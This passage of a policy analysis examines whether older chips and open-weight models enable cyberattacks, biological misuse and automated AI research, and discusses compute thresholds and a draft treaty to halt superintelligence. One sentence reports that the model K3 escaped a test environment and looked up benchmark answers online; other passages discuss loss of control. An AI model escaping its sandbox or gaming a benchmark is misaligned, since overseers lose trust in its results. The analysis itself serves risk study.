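Three weeks earlier, the NCSC's chief executive had warned mainly about the future. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the Linux kernel project had fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month, but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. The two accounts are compatible if attackers are mostly trying old weaknesses more often rather than exploiting newly discovered ones. That also fits events in the summer, when models from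 Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that in most of those cases the models got in by basic means such as exposed passwords.

So the victim's defences limit a single attack on a poorly protected network, while chips matter more for the scale of a campaign and for difficult targets. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months safety researchers find* describes a study in which GPT-5.3 Codex, given two million tokens, could handle hacking tasks that take people 3.1 hours. Given ten million, it could handle tasks that take people 10.5 hours. An owner of several thousand H20s could run thousands of agents at once with that many tokens each. A criminal group with one server could not, though it could do a lot of damage slowly.

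### Biology: what a general model adds for a novice

General models contain a lot of biological knowledge. In 2025, SecureBio and its partners published the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of hard questions about practical laboratory problems. Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties, and OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%. A fine-tuned version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b roughly matched o3 in biology. OpenAI designed gpt-oss-120b to fit in 80 GB of memory, so a single A100 can run it.

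It is much harder to find out whether this knowledge helps a novice do something dangerous. Most trials compare people who have a model with people who have only the internet. In a 2024 trial by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, teams planned a hypothetical attack, and the models of the time made no statistically significant difference to how workable the plans were. In a trial Anthropic ran a year later on one part of such planning, participants with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those with Claude Opus 4 scored 63%. The margins of error were 13 points, but the gap was large enough that Anthropic released the model with stricter safeguards.

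Turning a written plan into a working weapon takes a lot of practical work. The best evidence on whether AI helps novices with such work comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a randomised trial with 153 participants. They spent up to eight weeks in a laboratory on harmless tasks that together simulate difficult virology work. Five of the 76 people with only the internet completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with four of the 77 who also had AI models.

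The trial had too few successes to detect a moderate effect on the whole sequence. People with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks. When the researchers pooled the tasks, their best estimate was that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models may therefore have hurt slightly, done nothing or helped a good deal. The safest conclusion is that mid-2025 models did not turn novices into competent laboratory workers in two months.

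The open-weight models of late 2026 are far stronger than any model used in these trials. The government tests of K3, GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro covered only hacking, and AISI warns against using its results to draw conclusions about other abilities. Repeating the laboratory trial with K3.1 Pro would be more useful than another set of exam questions.

Computing power is hardly a barrier here. One person asking a model questions for months needs at most three servers, and much less hardware if the model is smaller. The harder requirements are hands-on skill, suitable equipment and materials, and time to repeat failed experiments, even when a model can provide possible reasons for the failure.

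### Specialised biological models

Other models learn from biological sequences instead of ordinary text. ESM3, which the American company EvolutionaryScale announced in 2024, was trained on proteins. Evo 2, which the non-profit Arc Institute released with its partners in 2025, was trained on DNA. These models can predict the effects of mutations and propose new sequences. They are mainly useful to people who already know how to test the results.

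Their training runs were small by the standards of language models. EvolutionaryScale reported 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the largest version of ESM3. The largest Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters and learned from 9.3 trillion letters of DNA, each of which counts as a token, so its training took about

6 × 40 × 10⁹ × 9.3 × 10¹² ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The next table shows how many chips could deliver this compute in 100 days at 40% of their peak BF16 throughput. The last row shows the compute level at which a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, would have required developers of biological sequence models to report to the government.

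| Model or limit | Training compute (FLOP) | H800s | A100s | H20s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESM3 (98 billion parameters) | 1.07 × 10²⁴ | 310 | 990 | 2,100 |
| Evo 2 (40 billion parameters) | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | 650 | 2,100 | 4,400 |
| Reporting level of 2023 | 10²³ | 29 | 93 | 200 |

These figures are optimistic. The Arc Institute said it used more than 2,000 H100s for several months, whereas the formula gives about a month. Biological models often use unusual designs that run less efficiently, and the project may have included failed runs. Even if the real requirement were three times the figure in the table, it would be under 2% of the H800s sold to China, and a university or medium-sized company could own that many chips.

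Running these models takes little hardware. Evo 2's weights fill 80 GB in BF16, so two H20s can hold them. The Arc Institute has published Evo 2's weights, while EvolutionaryScale has published weights only for a much smaller version of ESM3.

EvolutionaryScale used its ESM3 model to create a working fluorescent protein quite unlike any known one. In 2025, researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute used Evo models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect only bacteria. The researchers were experts and started from one of the best-understood viruses in biology, but only 16 of the about 300 designs they tested in the laboratory produced working viruses. The result shows that experts can design a whole working genome with AI, but it doesn't show that the same models could design a virus dangerous to people.

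Data is probably a tighter limit than chips for that purpose. Public databases hold trillions of letters of DNA, but a sequence does not reveal how an organism behaves in a human body. Learning that requires measurements, which are scarce and slow to collect. The Evo 2 team also left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data. *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black et al., 2025) found that further training could restore some of the missing ability, so leaving those viruses out only partly protects against someone who has the weights and the data.

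Defences also exist outside the model. Many DNA synthesis companies screen orders for dangerous sequences. In 2025, Microsoft researchers and several such companies reported that the screening software could miss some AI-redesigned proteins, but that updated software caught most of them. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) warn in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that biotechnology may nevertheless favour attackers so strongly that defenders could not cope even with better models.

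### AI systems that do AI research

The danger from automated AI research is less direct. A model that improves other models might help its owner build one that is much better at hacking or designing pathogens than anything available for download. *The Closing Window* therefore counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it can substantially help to develop a directly harmful one. It argues that such models could bring rapid gains in algorithmic efficiency "through inference alone". If so, a stock of chips that is good at inference would be much more dangerous than its training capacity suggests.

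AI systems already do parts of AI research. In 2025, Google DeepMind reported that its agent AlphaEvolve had sped up an important piece of the software used to train Gemini by 23%, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. Zhipu used AI agents to build realistic programming environments and write challenges for its model GLM-5.3 to practise on, ChinaTechNews reports. Developers need thousands of such environments for reinforcement learning, so building them is a useful part of AI research, and software can check much of the output.

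Longer and more open-ended projects are harder to assess. In 2024, METR compared AI agents with human experts on seven research engineering tasks. The best agents scored about four times as high as the experts when both had two hours, but the experts scored about twice as high when both had 32 hours. Agents have improved greatly since then. The increase in very-high-effort code at OpenAI, described earlier, suggests that they now contribute to larger pieces of work, but it does not measure how well they choose what to investigate.

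Open-weight models come close to the best closed ones at the programming involved. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, the open-weight K3.1 Pro scored 65.7%, compared with 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI found that the best open and closed models of early 2026 differed by an average of 8 points on its general index, about the same as the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Neither measure tests research judgement, such as deciding which of a hundred ideas deserves an expensive experiment. A public comparison of open and closed models' research judgement would help a lot.

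A laboratory would also have trouble trusting its agents' results. According to Constantin, K3 escaped from a test environment in August and looked up a benchmark's answers online. If a laboratory's agents behaved like that, it would get excellent scores without making progress, unless skilled people checked the work.

### Chips for experiments

Most new ideas in AI fail, and researchers usually find out only by training something. Training takes much more computing than running the AI agents that propose the ideas. An H800 at 40% utilisation needs about seven hours to do 10¹⁹ FLOP, the size of the largest runs in Patel and Han's study of data and training recipes. Running 10,000 DeepSeek-V4-Pro agents takes about 2,500 H20s. The table shows how many H800s their experiments would need if each agent did one a day.

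| Size of each experiment (FLOP) | H800s needed | Share of the H800s sold to China |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 2,900 | 2.5% |
| 10²⁰ | 29,000 | 25% |
| 10²¹ | 293,000 | 250% |

Even the largest of these experiments uses only about 1/300 of the compute that went into training GPT-3. At 10¹⁹ FLOP each, the experiments use nearly eight times as much peak arithmetic capacity as the agents. At 10²⁰ FLOP each, they would occupy a quarter of the H800s that Nvidia sold to China, and those chips belong to many companies.

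An owner could run fewer agents and choose experiments more carefully. A cluster of 2,048 H800s can do about 70 experiments of 10²¹ FLOP a day, enough for a respectable research programme. Some work needs hardly any training, such as writing faster software for running models, building better tools for agents and creating new practice tasks. The 2.2-fold speed-up of V4-Pro on H20s came from this kind of engineering. But an improvement that appears only in large runs has to be tested at that scale, and one run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take the same cluster two weeks.

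Whitfill and Wu, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), used spending and staff data from four AI companies to estimate how far extra researchers can make up for a lack of compute. When they counted all research compute together, they found that researchers could replace compute quite easily. When they assumed instead that useful experiments must grow along with the largest models, they found that researchers could hardly replace compute at all. The data could not settle which assumption is right, and four companies is a small sample.

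Owners of older chips could run a serious automated laboratory with a few thousand H800s and a strong open-weight model, provided that small experiments are enough for what they are trying to improve. Where progress depends on testing at the scale of the largest models, they would fall further behind as that scale grows, however many agents they ran.

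## Judging the risk by absolute or by relative capability

The owner of 2,048 H800s can train a better model every year and still fall further behind the leading developers. Whether those chips become more or less dangerous over time depends on whether one judges the risk by what the models can do or by how they compare with the leading developers' models.

An absolute threshold is a fixed level of capability, or of compute, that counts as dangerous regardless of what the best models can do. A relative threshold rises as the best models improve. For example, it might cover every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run.

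### How the two standards diverge

Suppose the owner's training budget is *S* and the largest run today takes *F*. Algorithmic efficiency improves *g*-fold a year for everybody, and the leading developers also increase their training compute *k*-fold a year. After *t* years, measured in today's terms, the owner's effective compute is *S* × *g*ᵗ and the leaders' is *F* × *k*ᵗ × *g*ᵗ. Dividing the second by the first gives a gap of

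(*F*/*S*) × *k*ᵗ.

Because *g* cancels out, the gap depends only on how fast the leaders add compute. Better methods improve what the owner can build without changing the gap.

The table starts with 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the cluster's 100-day budget and 10²⁷ FLOP for the largest run. It uses *g* = 3, a cautious value, and *k* = 4, which is between the fivefold yearly growth since 2020 and the doubling over the past year.

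| End of year | Owner's effective compute | Leaders' effective compute | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 7.0 × 10²⁴ | 1.0 × 10²⁷ | 143-fold |
| 2027 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²⁸ | 571-fold |
| 2028 | 6.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.4 × 10²⁹ | 2,286-fold |
| 2029 | 1.9 × 10²⁶ | 1.7 × 10³⁰ | 9,143-fold |

Suppose that a dangerous ability takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train with the methods of 2026. The owner can reach it after about 2.4 years, in the spring of 2029. But a rule that covers only models within a factor of ten of the largest run would not apply to this owner in 2026, and by 2029 the owner would be 64 times further from the rule's limit.

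The model is too simple in at least two ways. Followers can copy and distil, so their *g* may be higher than the leaders', which would narrow the gap. The leaders also cannot quadruple their compute forever, and if they stopped, the gap would stay the same while the owner's models kept improving.

### Who gets a capability first

In 2017 it cost more than $1,000 to train a program to recognise the pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection, with 93% accuracy. By 2021 it cost $5. Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of falling costs. The access effect is that more people can afford a given level of performance. The performance effect is that everyone, including the richest developer, gets more performance for the same money.

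They illustrate this with an imaginary "Capability X" and three developers with fixed budgets. After one round of efficiency gains, only the largest developer can train a model with X. After a second round a medium-sized company can too, and after a third so can an individual. By then the largest developer has gone well beyond X. Because the same efficiency gains that spread X also give the largest developer new capabilities, it should normally encounter each danger first. Some specialised biological models are exceptions. Training AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth of the compute used to train GPT-3.

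The 50-fold saving that Mertens and colleagues found for a modest test score illustrates the access effect. The leaders have relied on more compute as well as efficiency. In the same data, the training compute of the highest-scoring models rose nearly 5,000-fold in about two years, and that increase alone could explain all of the improvement in the top score.

### When distance from the frontier matters

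In a direct contest, success depends on being better than the opponent. Pilz and colleagues give the example of automated trading, where a tiny speed advantage can capture most of the profit. Military rivalry is similar in some ways. If export controls are meant to keep American forces and companies ahead of Chinese ones, a fixed stock of A100s and H20s matters less every year, as long as the leaders' computing power keeps growing.

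Being ahead could also protect people outside such contests. A company with a stronger model can look for software flaws before attackers find them with a weaker one. It can also run far more copies, which would help even if the models were about equally good.

But a better model protects a hospital only after someone has used it there and installed the fixes. Pilz and colleagues note that automated defence may need access to sensitive networks and permission to act without waiting for a person. Many organisations that most need this protection are slow to install even ordinary updates. Many targets can therefore remain easy to attack even when defenders have better models than attackers.

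The lead also gives governments time to prepare. Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls the period between a capability's appearance in the best models and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". During that period, governments know roughly what criminals will soon be able to do. They can expand the screening of DNA orders, stockpile protective equipment, or help power companies rework their security. Better forecasts lengthen the buffer by letting preparations start earlier, and limited delays in publishing new models lengthen it by postponing wide availability.

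*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion. It argues that controlling what AI developers build and who gets it becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that such controls also block useful applications. It therefore recommends that society reduce the harm a given capability does once it has spread.

How long owners of older chips take to catch up with frontier models depends mostly on whether anyone publishes the weights of a comparable model. An owner who waits for an open-weight model gets roughly the frontier's abilities after three to ten months. An owner who had to train an equivalent model on 2,048 H800s would probably need about two years. Restrictions on old chips could help preserve the two-year delay, but only if developers stopped publishing the weights of such models.

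Toner separates "frontier targets", which concern the best systems of the day, from "fixed-capability targets", such as keeping a novice from getting help with smallpox. Toner thinks chip export controls are useless for stopping somebody with eight GPUs in a basement, but could plausibly limit how many developers can build a world-class cluster. This fits the evidence on older chips, since eight A100s can already run GLM-5.3.

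Toner accepts that adaptation might fail. Progress might be so fast that several new threats arrive at once, or a new technique might suddenly make already public models much better at hacking. The argument also does not cover AI systems that escape human control, because people have no experience of adapting to those.

### When a lead does not protect

Some harms are equally bad whether or not excellent frontier models exist. If a model can reliably guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, the virus is just as infectious when another model is a thousand times larger. Pilz and colleagues point out that defenders also can't count on a better protein model to find a cure.

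Defences may also come too late, even if they eventually succeed. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, accept that it may eventually be possible to secure all critical computer systems, but they expect a period before then when AI can attack systems that are not yet secure.

Loss of control raises a more serious version of the same difficulty. A careful company might recognise that its newest model was uncontrollable and refuse to use it. But as Pilz and colleagues point out, falling compute requirements would let more and more developers build such a model, until somebody less careful did. The leader's restraint would also shrink the lead that was supposed to provide protection.

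A reasonable reply is that protection can come from sources other than AI. A person with perfect instructions for making a virus still needs materials and equipment, and governments can control those. This makes the danger of a given model depend partly on conditions in the world, such as these controls, but not on how good the best model is.

A more practical weakness of the absolute standard is that nobody knows where to put the line. The evidence on whether models help novices in a laboratory is thin, and a test score cannot settle the question. Hacking has no single line either, because although a model either can or can't reproduce a known flaw, the number of companies one attacker can target keeps rising with the number of chips. An absolute standard seems right in principle for biology, but for hacking it has to be combined with a judgement about how large the stock of chips is and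 how good the victims' defences are.

### Whether the gap closes by itself

A 9,000-fold gap in compute sounds overwhelming, but extra compute brings diminishing returns. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that these are strong enough for models with small, fixed budgets to end up nearly as good as the best. They start from a formula for the error a language model makes in predicting text:

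*L*(*C*) = 1070 × *C*^−0.155 + 1.7.

Here *C* is effective training compute. The 1.7 stays the same however much compute is used, and each tenfold increase in *C* cuts the remainder by about 30%. The leader reaches the flat part of the curve first, and a follower whose effective compute keeps growing reaches it later.

They assume that the same money buys 1.4 times as much computing each year and that algorithmic efficiency improves 2.8-fold, so a fixed budget in dollars gains 3.92-fold a year in effective compute. The leaders also spend 3.57 times as much money each year. If both start with equal budgets, setting the derivative of the difference to zero shows that the gap in error is greatest after

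*t* = ln(ln(3.92 × 3.57)/ln 3.92) / (0.155 × ln 3.57) ≈ 3.3 years.

After that, the relative capability of an owner who cannot buy new chips shrinks, because the owner misses the 1.4-fold yearly gain from better hardware. Over five years, the owner's effective compute grows about 170-fold, compared with about 930-fold for someone who can spend the same budget on newer hardware.

The argument still works for a fixed stock, though more slowly. Putting the effective compute from the table above into the error formula gives a gap of 0.081 at the end of 2026 and 0.068 at the end of 2029. The leaders' advantage in compute grows 64-fold in that time, yet their advantage in predicting text gets slightly smaller. (The constants come from older models, so the direction is more trustworthy than the exact numbers.)

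However, people don't fear a model because it predicts text well. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that shares three authors with the earlier paper, shows that the conclusion depends on how ability is measured. If the measure has an upper limit, as a test score does, the follower always catches up eventually. If it has no limit, the gap persists unless the measure grows extremely slowly with compute, more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute.

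Suppose one model does each step of a job correctly 99% of the time, another does so 99.9% of the time, and any mistake ruins the job. On a 10-step job, they succeed 90% and 99% of the time, a difference most users would hardly notice. On a 500-step job, they succeed 0.7% and 61% of the time. Someone who needs short jobs done would therefore consider the models nearly equal, while someone who needs a long attack carried out unaided would consider the first one useless.

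On the capability scale of Ho, Denain and colleagues, ability rises by 0.168 for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute. In the worked example, the owner's score rises by 0.55 in three years, but the gap to the leaders grows from 0.83 to 1.53.

Chess is an example of how both descriptions can be true. The strongest chess programs still improve with more computing power, which gives an advantage in a match between two of them. But any cheap smartphone can run a program that beats the world champion, so a person who only wants to beat humans no longer needs a supercomputer.

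Diminishing returns mostly support judging the risk by absolute capability, because they mean that owners of older chips will probably reach any fixed ability the leaders have reached, as long as efficiency keeps improving. Fogelson and colleagues conclude that, for such abilities, restrictions on a rival's compute only delay the rival. In open-ended contests, the restrictions could keep working.

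The prediction is also about the long run, and the evidence so far is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues found that, on one test, the best models sold at a fixed low price had nearly caught up with the best models overall. This is evidence about what people can afford to run rather than train, because companies with large budgets trained many of the cheap models. When the researchers used a model's size as a rough stand-in for training cost, the gap looked constant or growing. They are also unsure whether the argument holds for reinforcement learning, where models practise new skills rather than only imitating a fixed body of text.

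### Thresholds in law

Governments have mostly set thresholds at fixed amounts of training compute. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Framework, which the Trump administration dropped in May 2025, used 10²⁶ FLOP. California's governor vetoed a bill with a compute threshold in 2024. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* argues that such thresholds, though imperfect, are one of the best available ways to decide which models need a closer look.

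A fixed threshold for training compute covers more models every year. Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. They projected that the world's total AI computing would grow about 4.1-fold a year and assumed that developers would use 30% to 40% of it to train models for release. They then divided this share among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023, when models of a given size together used roughly ten times as much computing as models a tenth as large.

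| Rule | Models in April 2025 | Median forecast | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10²⁵ FLOP | About 30 | 165 by the end of 2028 | 103–306 |
| Above 10²⁶ FLOP | 2 | 81 by the end of 2028 | 45–148 |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run | Not given | 14–16 new models a year | 6–35 a year |

The forecast probably undercounts smaller models, because the underlying database lists only notable models. Still, a regulator with a fixed threshold needs more staff each year, while its workload would stay steady if the threshold were set relative to the frontier.

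Neither a fixed compute threshold nor a frontier-relative one corresponds to a fixed level of capability. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, matching a model that took 10²⁵ FLOP to train in August 2025 will take only about 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP by the end of 2028. A law meant to cover models with those abilities would have to lower its threshold every year. If the threshold stays fixed, equally capable models will fall below it. A frontier-relative threshold makes this worse because it rises over time.

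Both kinds of rule would fail to cover much of what people can do with older chips, because the 2,048-chip cluster can perform less than 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, and pre-training DeepSeek-V4-Pro also took less than that. A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would not cover even most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models.

### A draft treaty with a much lower limit

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) expects superhuman AI to cause human extinction if companies build it with anything like current methods. It has drafted a treaty based on the absolute standard, in which Scher and colleagues propose that the United States and China lead a worldwide halt. They admit that neither government wants this today.

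The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. People could keep using models that predate the treaty, but could not train them further with more than 10²³ FLOP. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility, open to inspectors.

These limits are meant to fit together. At half of their peak FP8 rate, 16 H100s perform

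16 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second.

The chips therefore reach 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days and 10²⁴ in two years, which matches the draft's figures. A small owner could carry out a run that should have been monitored, but a banned run would be very slow. With A100s, the banned run would take about four years, because they lack FP8.

The draft measures chips by the "total processing performance" scale of the American export rules and sets the limit at 253,440 points. That allows 16 H100s, 50 A100s or 107 H20s outside any monitored facility. Owners of H20s get far more memory under this limit. Sixteen H100s have 1.28 TB, enough for full training of a model with about 80 billion parameters, while 107 H20s have over 10 TB, enough for about 640 billion.

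They could also run four copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro, each of which takes 24 H20s. Scher and colleagues allow this deliberately, because they do not consider existing models catastrophically dangerous. They wrote in 2025, before an open-weight model had completed a simulated attack on a company network. If governments came to think that a published model was too dangerous, a limit of 16 H100s would not stop people from running it.

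Existing chips are central to the plan by Scher and colleagues. They argue that old chips will still matter as new ones arrive, because "risk derives from the absolute number of unmonitored chips", not from their share of the world's total. Countries would have 120 days to find and register all their larger clusters. Scher and colleagues expect that intelligence services could locate a site with 10,000 chips fairly easily, are unsure about one with 1,000, and think that finding one with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult.

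A determined government could exploit this. Suppose it hid a thousand sites with 107 H20s each, in total about 7% of the H20s that Nvidia sold. At the draft's optimistic rate of use, those sites could together perform 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days. After the losses that Epoch AI estimates for training across many sites, this would be worth about a quarter as much, or 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is still 36 times the treaty's limit. The project would break the treaty and involve many people who might reveal it. The limit on each site makes such cheating harder but cannot prevent it without good intelligence.

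### Whether the limit is too low

One objection to the treaty is that it bans things the world has already survived. The largest training runs of 2025 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and caused no catastrophe. Sixteen H100s working in 16-bit arithmetic would need almost 2,000 years to do as much computation as one of these runs. One reader of the draft calculated that 64 H100s would need about 50 years even if training methods became ten times as efficient, and therefore proposed allowing clusters of that size.

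MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* replies that the limit has to be safe for future methods as well as present ones. MIRI imagines the treaty taking effect one or two years after it was written, by which time 10²⁴ FLOP would be enough to train a more capable model. The limit is also meant to stay clear of dangerous capabilities, and nobody knows how much compute it takes to train an automated AI researcher, let alone a superhuman system.

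How much future methods matter depends on how fast they improve. Suppose the treaty took effect at the end of 2027. If methods had improved 10× a year since the release of Grok 4 in July 2025, matching that model would take about 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than twice the limit. If they had improved 3× a year, it would take 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the limit would look very strict. MIRI's low limit is easier to defend if one believes the faster estimates.

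The fog argument supports caution, but it is a weaker reason for this particular number than it looks, because it would support 10²³ or a ban on all training just as well. MIRI accepts that setting the limit too low would lose a great deal of value, and says it is not attached to the exact figures. The number is best read as a judgement, made with very little evidence, about how much to give up for safety.

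The draft also restricts research. If the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third each year, the largest cluster that can safely go unmonitored shrinks at the same rate. A limit of sixteen H100s would have to drop to about five after one year and to fewer than two after the second. Within a few more years, inspectors would have to worry about home computers. Scher and colleagues dislike banning research, but they see no other way to keep a compute limit effective.

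### Untracked chips and better methods together

Peter Barnett, who helped write the draft treaty, examines this interaction in *The Closing Window*, which lists 15 developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI and marks which ones cause or aggravate others. Algorithmic progress and untracked chips make each other more dangerous, because better methods make the untracked chips more capable, and fewer hidden chips are then needed to reach a given capability.

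The table shows the second half of this for an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train at the end of 2026. It assumes that the compute requirement falls by a factor of three each year and that the owner runs H800s for 100 days at 40% of their BF16 peak.

| End of year | Compute needed (FLOP) | H800s needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 29,000 |
| 2027 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 9,800 |
| 2028 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3,300 |
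| 2029 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 1,100 |

MIRI estimates that intelligence services could probably find the 2026 cluster, but that their chances of finding the 2029 cluster are unclear. Growth in untracked chips and algorithmic progress multiply each other's effects. If the number of untracked chips doubles in a year while the number needed for a given training run falls to a third, those chips can support six times as many such runs. Barnett rates losing track of hardware as difficult to reverse and algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, since people cannot unlearn a method.

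Barnett also argues that governments will not see the moment when restraint becomes impossible. Nobody knows how many hidden chips are too many, how to predict what a model will be able to do before training it, or how to measure whether a system could drive AI research by itself. The world might notice a threshold only after passing it. Barnett therefore recommends acting early, while measures such as registering chips are still fairly cheap.

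This is persuasive for measures that impose a small burden and less so for those that impose a large one, because people can use a limit they cannot see to justify almost any amount of haste. Nuclear non-proliferation took international inspectors, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. Governments could enforce it at least partly because weapons depend on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck. Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb had kept falling, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large enough plot of soil.

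New accelerators have a bottleneck of this kind because a handful of factories make nearly all of them, but chips already sold have passed through it. Barnett agrees that governments could track new production much more easily than find existing chips, and lists identifying those stockpiles first among the things to do now.
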